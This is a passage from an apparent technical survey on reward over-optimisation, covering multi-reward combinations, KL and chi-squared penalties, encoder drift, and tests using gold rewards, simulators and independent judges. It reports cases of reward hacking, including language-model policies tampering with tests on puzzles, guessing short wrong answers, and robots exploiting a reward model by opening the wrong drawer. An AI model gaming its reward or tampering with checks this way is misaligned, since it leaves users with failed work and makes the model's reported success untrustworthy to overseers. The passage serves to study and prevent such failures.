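and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes, raising it when the average behavioural score is too low and lowering it when there is room to spare. Before the exploit, the best policy produces A 20% of the time and B 80%, with λ at 0.6. After the exploit, it produces A and C half the time each and never produces B. The average behavioural score is exactly 0.5 in both cases, so the constraint holds even though half the outputs exploit the encoder. If each output has to be acceptable, the designer needs a condition on each output.

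When two scores are multiplied, neither may be negative. Damani and colleagues point out that if a correctness reward is multiplied by a negative number, the policy loses reward by being correct. RLFR's reward is a product of non-negative scores, while ProFIL filters a correctness reward by a latent score. Potential-based shaping terms must be added rather than multiplied, because they cancel only in a sum.

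### When one score is easier to earn

If the two scores are added, the policy can collect one while ignoring the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a tool-using model, describes this weakness in a reward that added points for grounding to points for correctness, so the model earned the grounding points even when its answer was wrong. *SAIL-RL* (2025) scored a model's decision about whether to reason, its reasoning and its final answer. Multiplying these scores instead of averaging them raised results on three benchmarks by 2.3 to 3.3 points.

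Damani and colleagues multiplied correctness by the output of a discriminator, a network trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. On the puzzles, this cut tampering to 1% and raised the share of puzzles truly solved from 20% to 60%. Adding the two scores worked much less well, because a tampered test still earned the full correctness reward even when the discriminator detected it. The choice between multiplying and adding made little difference for fixing bugs in programs, where small edits tended to look human and the two scores therefore conflicted less.

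*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training drifts towards the easier score. Suppose one behaviour always earns the easy score and earns the hard one 10% of the time, while another earns the easy score 10% of the time and the hard one 91%. With equal weights, the first averages 0.55 and the second 0.505. In the paper's simplified model, training ends up with the first behaviour, whichever one the policy produced more often at the start, although most designers would want the second.

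They tested this by rewarding a 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for answers shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| Reward | Solved within four attempts (%) | Average length (tokens) | Answers both short and correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 | 11.8 |
| Equal-weight sum | 22.0 | 9 | 20.7 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 | 20.0 |
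| Product | 21.9 | 9 | 20.5 |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | 22.2 | 9 | 20.6 |
| Gated reward | 58.1 | 175 | 33.2 |

Most of these policies learned to guess an answer without working it out. A low weight on brevity didn't prevent this, partly because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and four are short, the short ones get the same advantage whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1.

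The product of the two scores also failed, although it gave no reward for a short wrong answer. (Li and colleagues took the minimum of the scores, which equals the product when both are 0 or 1.) It also gave no reward for a long correct answer, so it did not encourage the policy to keep its working. The gated policy's answers were both short and correct 33.2% of the time, so that policy would have scored higher under the product than the policy trained on the product. The product therefore had a better optimum that training did not reach.

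Their gated reward is

P·(1 + λA)/(1 + λ),

where P is the primary score, A the auxiliary one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. The policy therefore receives some reward for correctness before it learns to be brief.

Li and colleagues had an exact check of correctness, which is usually unavailable for a latent reward, and they designed the auxiliary scores themselves. To choose the primary score, they trained briefly on each one alone and picked the one that changed the policy least. This method selected correctness in every setting they tested. But a nearly constant score would also change the policy very little, so the method needs a separate check that the chosen score measures something useful.

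### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits how far any of these rewards can move the policy. How well it works depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

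Suppose the reference policy's proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and that the highest scores are all errors. A new policy could produce outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15. If it instead produces outputs that score above a million in 0.001% of cases, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.0003. This second policy is almost identical to the reference and no more useful, even though its average proxy score is much higher.

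This doesn't work with a light-tailed score. If the probability of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ, both of these policies would have a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough raises the true value to any level.

They examined two language-model reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

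Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety, because errors are rarely independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues also prove only that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, and training may not find them.

A cosine or a probe's probability has an upper limit, so it can't be heavy-tailed, whereas a linear reward head has no built-in limit. Capping the score prevents the failure caused by heavy tails, but not over-optimisation in general. Robometer's score never exceeds 1, yet it still led a robot to open the wrong drawer. A cap also causes errors when very large values are real, as with a trading system's profits and losses.

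### Penalising unusual states

Most KL penalties compare the actions that two policies would take in the same state, but small changes in action can add up to a large change in which states the policy visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Doses only slightly smaller than the reference policy's take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over time.

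They propose penalising the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, μ and μ₀ (how often each policy takes each action in each state), with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E[μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a)] − 1,

averaged over what the new policy does. If a policy confines itself to behaviour that made up a tenth of the reference policy's, χ² is 9 and the KL divergence is 2.3. For behaviour that made up a thousandth, χ² is 999 and the KL divergence only 6.9. The two policies in the heavy-tailed example have χ² values of about 100,000 and 100 million, so this penalty grows in the case where the KL penalty vanishes.

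Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions of the reference policy. They then prove that

(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r)·[(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here J and Ĵ are the true and proxy returns, averaged per step, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must be better than the reference.

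For the drawer robot, a policy confined to the wrong-drawer runs that made up 14.1% of its earlier behaviour has a χ² of about 6.1. If r were 0.8, the bound would promise an improvement only if the average proxy reward rose by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The bound suggests maximising

Ĵ(π) − σ̂·√(1 − r²)·√χ²,

so a better-correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty.

The guarantee has several conditions. The new policy must never do anything that the reference policy has no chance of doing. The designer has to know r, which requires true labels for a representative sample of the reference policy's behaviour. χ² also has to be estimated. Their method uses a discriminator trained to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and the discriminator can make mistakes. Even when these conditions are met, there may be no policy with a positive bound. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating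 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations and in chatbot training, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Higher numbers are better. The traffic and glucose numbers are in thousands.

| True reward | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
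|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The χ² penalty helped most in glucose control, where it achieved most of the possible improvement and the KL penalty achieved none. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent, so only the change from KL to χ² could matter, and the gain was small. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each method's penalty strength was chosen to maximise the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

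### Fixed, refitted and shared encoders

These guarantees assume that the proxy stays the same during training. With a latent reward, this depends on whether the designer freezes the encoder, refits it from time to time, or lets it share weights with the policy.

Sharing weights is cheap because one network both acts and scores. However, behavioural training can change what a feature means without changing what the policy does. Suppose one feature of a robot's encoder tracks how far the middle drawer is open, another tracks how far the gripper has moved, and the reward reads only the drawer feature. Further training might mix the two features while the next layer learns to undo the mixing. The robot would move exactly as before. But if the mixing amounts to a rotation by 30 degrees, the old reward head now computes

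0.87 × drawer + 0.5 × gripper,

and pays the robot for moving its gripper even when the drawer stays shut. Nothing in the behavioural loss discourages such a change, because that loss depends only on the robot's actions.

A frozen copy of the encoder avoids this drift but can't adapt, so refitting the reward at intervals on fresh labels is a compromise. The designer can score a fixed set of labelled runs before and after each refit to see whether the reward's meaning has changed. Stored rewards from the old version also need recalculating, or the policy will train on two rewards at once.

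Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator continuously alongside the policy, which helped on puzzles but caused instability on stories. On the puzzles, tampering rose at around step 30 and then fell back to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. A frozen discriminator could not have adapted in this way. When they trained a discriminator on the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down as each network adjusted to the other. Training became more stable when they gave the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone, which act as a fixed representation while the discriminator continues to change.

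In the experiments, demonstrations written by humans or models anchored the discriminator. R2M's scorer also changes during training, but it has no such anchor because it learns from its own rankings.

### Reusing the policy's own encoder

In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) start with an industrial robot that already has an image encoder and a set of successful demonstrations from imitation learning. They propose freezing a copy of the encoder and using it to compare the end of each new attempt with the ends of the demonstrations.

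The method stores the vector of every final frame instead of averaging them, so two different ways to succeed can both count. For a new vector z of length 1, it finds the k nearest stored vectors, takes their average squared distance d, and computes the score

exp(−d/τ),

where τ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. If the nearest vectors have a cosine of 0.95 with z, d is 0.1, and with τ = 0.1 the score is 0.37. At a cosine of 0.99, it is 0.82. The robot receives this reward only at the end of an attempt. To avoid rewarding a lucky moment, the designer can use the lowest score over the last few frames.

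Reinforcement learning would then train a small second controller that adds limited corrections to the original policy's movements. The original policy stays fixed, which preserves its skills and keeps the combined system fairly close to the demonstrations.

Schaffer and colleagues' work is a research proposal, and so far they have measured only the imitation-trained robot. After 245 demonstrations, the robot placed a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials. They aim for a success detector that accepts at most 2% of failures and at least 90% of successes, and they plan to have people check outcomes without seeing the scores.

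The closest existing method, *SRPO* (2025), takes its representation from a separately pretrained world model. According to Schaffer and colleagues, it compares failed attempts with successful ones from the same batch and still needs a success signal to tell them apart.

Reusing the policy's encoder saves work, but the policy and its reward can then miss the same distinctions. If the encoder gives nearly the same vector to a cube in the container and a cube held just above it, the policy may fail to let go, and the reward won't correct it. Luo and colleagues' drawer classifier suggests that a policy's own features can be good enough, but they fitted it on labelled failures as well as successes. Schaffer and colleagues' basic version uses only successes, with labelled failures as an optional addition.

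### What earlier training leaves behind

A policy also brings tendencies from earlier training, and even a correct reward may not remove them. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and many were then trained on a different object. The reward was always correct for the current goal.

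Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, usually ones it had not been trained to reach, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. They then gave each object a single score for each agent. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Agents generally followed shape more than colour. They also kept pursuing goals from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it learned to value the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

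Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Diamond shape | Cross shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

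When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. It needs only 1 more to reach 2, split equally between its two features. The agent then reaches the red cross reliably and earns full reward. But a red diamond is now worth 2.5, so an agent that follows these values would usually choose the diamond over the cross if both were present. The second stage can't reveal this if its mazes never contain a diamond.

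Their full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 88% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77%, so earlier training matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87%, so the order usually made little difference. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm, at most two training stages and a single run per agent. Their results may not carry over to large models, whose goals may not divide neatly into features such as colour and shape.

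The mazes suggest that imitation could leave a robot with a habit that goes uncorrected because it never conflicts with the latent reward during training. For example, if every demonstration begins with the upper drawer shut, the robot may learn to pull whichever drawer is easiest to reach. In Brown and Young's model, placing a second, unrewarded object in the training mazes lowers the value of that object's features. The designer can similarly weaken the drawer habit by including scenes during reinforcement learning in which the habit and the reward favour different drawers.

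## Testing for over-optimisation

Scenes where a habit and the reward favour different drawers are useful only if somebody checks which drawer the robot opened. The reward can't be that check, because training raises it whether or not the behaviour improves. Designers need a separate test with four steps.

1. Choose a measure of the true objective and keep it out of training. For the drawer, this could be the simulator's record of which drawer moved. For text, it could be people's judgements.
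2. Raise the optimisation pressure in steps, from none to more than the final policy will need.
3. At each step, score a fresh sample of outputs with both the proxy and the true measure. Plot both scores against the distance from the starting policy, usually √KL.
4. Look at the outputs with the highest proxy scores.

Keeping the true measure out of training also means not using it to pick the best checkpoint or penalty strength. A designer who does use it for either choice needs another set of labels to evaluate the final result.

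The warning sign of over-optimisation is a fall in the true score, which can happen even when the proxy score barely moves. In *What Broke & Why*, a tool-using model's training score stayed near 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A gap between the two curves isn't a bad sign in itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly, so choosing outputs by it doesn't lower the true score.

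Looking at the highest-scoring outputs can reveal errors that a random sample would mostly miss. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 simulated drawer runs by their Robometer score. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all runs but 13 of the top 16. Huang and colleagues describe a chatbot whose reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Anyone reading the top answers would probably notice this.

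### The gold-reward experiment

Plotting a full curve takes many labels, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

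The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, they found that it followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

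Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data. The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, also correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation lowered their gold scores less. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

### Best-of-n step by step

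Best-of-n sampling is the easiest way to start a test because it requires no training and the distance can be calculated from the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 32, KL is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50, so d = √KL = 1.58. Suppose the gold score is d(1 − 0.3d) and, for simplicity, the proxy score equals d.

| n | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
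| 32 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at n = 43. At n = 64 it is still 0.83, so a designer who tested only n = 32 and n = 64 would see what looks like a harmless plateau. The average proxy score can't fall as n grows, because adding answers never lowers the highest proxy score among them.

Comparing different optimisation methods at the same KL is misleading. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves for the two methods looked more alike. A test of two rewards should therefore use the same optimisation method for both.

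A small KL does not rule out over-optimisation either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The KL at the end was only about 0.007. If that figure is an average per token, as training software often reports, the KL for a 300-token answer would be about 2. Reports should specify whether their KL is per token or per answer.

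Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Larger gold models and more labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly with √(log M), so extra labels brought steadily smaller gains. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well.

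They derive this pattern from a simple model in which the gain in gold reward can't exceed

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of gold rewards, K the KL budget, and p the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to the current prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

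However, the model assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A good representation is valuable because it lets us infer the rewards of unlabelled responses from labelled ones. We therefore can't use the bound to estimate how much a better representation would help.

A weakness of both experiments is that a language model produces the gold score. Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may be strongly correlated, in which case the gold model would miss some of the proxy's mistakes. The set-up also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their result with human preferences or by training a policy.

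### When both usual checks pass

A simulator avoids shared errors because it records what physically happened. *CriticHack* used such a record, and its drawer experiments show that even a true success rate can hide damage.

Designers usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks, but policies trained on it opened the wrong drawer more often. To check that the reward was responsible, Luo and colleagues trained five policies on Robometer and five on the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer. All ten had the same starting policy, optimiser, budget and 512 random seeds for evaluation. All five Robometer policies became more successful but also made more wrong-drawer failures. Three more policies for each reward confirmed the pattern.

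They also trained three policies using a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and three using the recipe that Robometer's developers recommend. That recipe rewards progress at each step and ends a run once Robometer classifies it as successful.

| Training reward | Change in success, simulation (points) | Change in wrong drawer, simulation (points) | Success, real arm (%) | Wrong drawer, real arm (%) |
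|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The real arm was a Franka Research 3 facing a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. It ran the policies from simulation without further training, for 120 trials per row. In the main comparison, which Luo and colleagues chose before the first trial, policies trained on Robometer failed on the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's measurement (95% confidence interval about 4 to 25).

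The usual accuracy check missed the problem because it pools all failures. Take one success and one failure at random. The chance that the success has the higher score, known as the AUROC, was 0.85 for Robometer on the starting policy's runs. But 352 of the 424 failures had achieved little and were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914 against successes. For the 72 wrong-drawer failures it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average:

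0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.85.

From the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures usually scored higher than successes (an AUROC of 0.37), and the overall figure was still 0.81.

The success rate did not reveal the problem because most of the new wrong-drawer failures replaced runs that would have failed anyway. Designers should therefore plot a separate curve for each known type of failure.

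### Checking the reward on the policy's own failures

Luo and colleagues propose a check that designers can do before training. The designers run the starting policy, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the runs with the candidate reward. The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace. The check takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training one policy.

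The designer has to work out which runs a failure could replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other run, so the designer should compare its score with the average over all runs. On the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube, but the starting policy picks a cube by its position. A decoy stack therefore mainly replaces a correct stack, so its score should be compared with those of successful runs.

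When both cubes were reddish, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase the number of decoy stacks if the near-red decoy was in the second position, but not if the cubes were swapped. They also predicted no increase if they kept the target in the first position and trained with both near-red and blue decoys.

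| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the runs they could replace | Wrong-object failures before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14 → 26 |
| Drawer, recommended recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17 → 20 |
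| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20 → 69 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position, Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18 → 0 |

The check's predictions were correct in all seven cases and in two more that tested a repaired reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of these nine predictions before training. In a separate set of five drawer runs, the gap between the failures' score and the average correlated at 0.80 with the growth in wrong-drawer failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures correlated with that growth at only 0.10.

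The prediction depends heavily on the choice of comparison, though. In the last two rows, the decoy stacks scored well above the average over all runs (0.34 and 0.30). A designer who had compared them with that average would have predicted that they would become more common, but they disappeared both times. The check also covers only failures that the starting policy already makes and somebody has thought to label, so it would miss a new exploit that the policy develops during training.

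### Scoring a corrected picture

If a reward fails the check, Luo and colleagues recommend changing the reward rather than optimising it less strongly. Wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the Robometer policies moved away from the starting policy, so stopping early would only have reduced these failures, not prevented them.

Their repair, which needs no success labels, removes the credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated run, they restore the saved scene for each of Robometer's eight camera frames, put the unnamed objects back where they started, and redraw the frames. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. A robot that pulled the upper drawer now seems to have pulled nothing, while a robot that opened the middle drawer keeps its credit.

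On the starting policy's runs, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measurement. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, the new reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

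Two controls support the explanation. When Luo and colleagues redrew the frames without moving anything back, decoy stacks rose from 26 out of 128 runs at the start to between 47 and 91, so the redrawing alone did not produce the improvement. They also tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the original 88 successes involved nudging another drawer.

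Re-rendering needs a list of the objects the instruction names and a simulator that can restore each scene. It also hides side effects from the reward. A robot that opens the middle drawer would lose no reward for also forcing the upper one open. This wasn't a visible problem here, since the share of runs that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points with the re-rendered reward and 5.0 with the simulator's measurement. But neither reward penalises such side effects, so they need to be measured separately.

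### Independent judges

Few tasks outside simulation have an exact record of the outcome. A common substitute is a judge, such as a person or a different language model, that is not shown the reward's scores and whose own scores are not used in training.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained language models on medical and science questions. A cheap language model acted as judge, marking the answers against lists of criteria, and its marks supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another developer marked the trained models' answers to a separate set of test questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for every training step.

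On the medical test, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Its score from the weaker judge kept rising, to 72%. On the science test, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

A judge that is too harsh by a constant amount would shift its whole curve without changing the shape, so constant bias can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. But a judge's errors could change as the policy's style changes, and this test can't rule that out. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined which criteria the cheap judge had wrongly accepted, and found signs of template-like shortcuts. A blind human check of a few hundred answers from before and after the peak would be stronger evidence.

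### Fresh labels and refitted probes

Tests for over-optimisation also need labels on new outputs, since training changes what the policy produces. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) fitted linear reward heads to frozen vision-language features and found that higher accuracy on preference pairs didn't always lead to better best-of-n choices. Retraining on verified outputs from the policy improved the choice of image captions but lowered accuracy on the benchmark. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with reward models that reason before scoring. These models beat simpler ones on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained on them.

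The designer should label a fresh sample of the trained policy's outputs and measure the reward's accuracy on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 40%, the designer needs about 390 labelled outputs from each policy. If the designer can label only a few outputs, a measure like InfoRM's, based on how far outputs are from the original answers, can help to choose some of them. The designer also needs a random sample, because such a measure will miss exploits that resemble ordinary outputs.

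The designer can use the fresh labels to retrain the reward, but will then need new ones for the test. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β·d·ln k. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

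The designer can also use fresh labels to check whether a latent reward failed because of its head or its encoder. As with the matched drawer pairs, they fit a new head to some of the labels and test it on the rest. If the new head does much better than the original on the trained policy's outputs, the designer can keep the encoder.

The policy's activations might also help detect over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues compared groups of eight over-optimised answers with groups of eight normal ones and found clear differences in their hidden states. The hidden states for the same text also changed considerably during training, so a detector fitted at the start may need refitting. One problem listed in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* is building probes that reveal when a reward model disagrees with held-out evaluations.

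### A fair test of learned features

All of these tests can show that a particular reward has failed. To find out whether learned features make a reward harder to exploit, researchers have to change the input to the reward and keep everything else the same.

For the drawer, the researchers could fit three rewards to the same 384 labelled runs. The first would take camera pixels as input, with its whole network trained from scratch. The second would take vectors from a frozen, pretrained encoder. The third would take vectors from the same encoder with random weights, to separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the network's design. The researchers should tune each reward the same amount and rescale all three to have the same spread on the starting policy's runs. Otherwise a reward with larger numbers would count for more against the same KL penalty.

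They would then train several policies on each reward, using the same starting policy and optimiser, and save checkpoints during training. They would compare true success and each type of failure at matched KL. They would also compare the highest true score each reward reaches and how far that score falls afterwards. Luo and colleagues' margins of error were 3 to 4 points with five policies per reward and 512 test runs per policy, so detecting a smaller difference would take more policies and more test runs.

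If the reward built on pretrained features resisted over-optimisation better than the pixel reward, this might only be because it was more accurate on ordinary runs. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. To test this explanation, the researchers could give the pixel reward more labels until its held-out error matched that of the feature reward, then train new policies on both. If the difference disappeared, the main benefit of the features would be reducing the number of labels needed. But if the pixel reward still broke down earlier, the features would be providing some protection against over-optimisation that held-out error doesn't measure.

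Several experiments come close to this design. When Luo and colleagues compared Robometer with their drawer classifier, the policies trained with the classifier made fewer wrong-drawer failures. They also moved slightly further from the starting policy, with a KL of 2.45 per decision compared with 2.15 for Robometer, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain the fewer failures. The difference in labels might.

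GRM's best-of-n test and the mathematics experiment by Nath and colleagues kept the labels the same, but compared ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained features. In RLFR's best-of-256 test, only the probes were trained on Gemini's grades. None of these experiments included a reward trained on raw input with the same labels.

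## Working without a pretrained representation

Designers sometimes have no suitable encoder. CLIP can't process readings from an unusual sensor, and even for images, every available encoder may fail the checks on matched pairs. Training a new encoder on a handful of runs may not work either, as Ma and colleagues found with VIP. The remaining options depend on what else the designer has, such as the robot's experience, examples of success, people who can answer questions, or a reward someone has already written.

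### Practising with imagined goals

The method in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (RIG) needs only camera images and a robot that can move. The robot first moves at random, and the designer trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the camera frames, using about 10,000 for most tasks. A VAE is an autoencoder with a KL penalty, like InfoRM's, that keeps its vectors close to a known distribution. A random vector from that distribution usually corresponds to a plausible scene.

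The robot then practises reaching goals, which are random vectors z_g that RIG draws. At each step, the robot receives the reward −‖z − z_g‖, where z is the vector of the current frame. After training, a person supplies a photograph of the scene they want, and its vector becomes the goal.

One movement can provide training data for many goals. If the robot pushes a puck left while aiming right, the movement still shows how to push left. RIG therefore replaces the goals in its stored data with new ones and recalculates the rewards. Half of the new goals come from the VAE and half from later frames of the same run.

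As the policy improves, it reaches scenes that the VAE has never encoded, and the vectors for these scenes may be arbitrary. RIG therefore keeps training the VAE on new frames. This changes the reward during training, but the VAE's loss depends only on images, so its updates don't push the encoder towards vectors that would raise the reward.

On a real arm, RIG pushed a puck to an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that worked directly on pixels. The two methods differed in both the policy's input and the reward. A simulated pushing test changed only the reward, and the policy learned faster when the reward used distance between VAE vectors instead of pixel distance. This second comparison is nearly a fair test of learned features, because neither reward used labels and the evaluation measured the puck's true position. But it compared policies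 after equal amounts of training, not at equal KL, and wasn't designed to detect a later decline in performance.

Rewards computed from the VAE can miss small objects. If a puck covers 1% of the image, the VAE can fail to encode it and still reconstruct the other 99% of the pixels well. A policy could then get close to the goal vector by putting the arm in the right place, wherever the puck is.

Imagined goals may also be impossible to reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG assumes the robot can reach every scene in its data at any time. If the data include both red and blue pucks, RIG may generate a goal with a red puck when the table holds only a blue one. The paper instead generates goals that fit the current scene. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) argues that this still lacks explicit physical reasoning, and builds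 physics into the VAE.

### Learning which states follow

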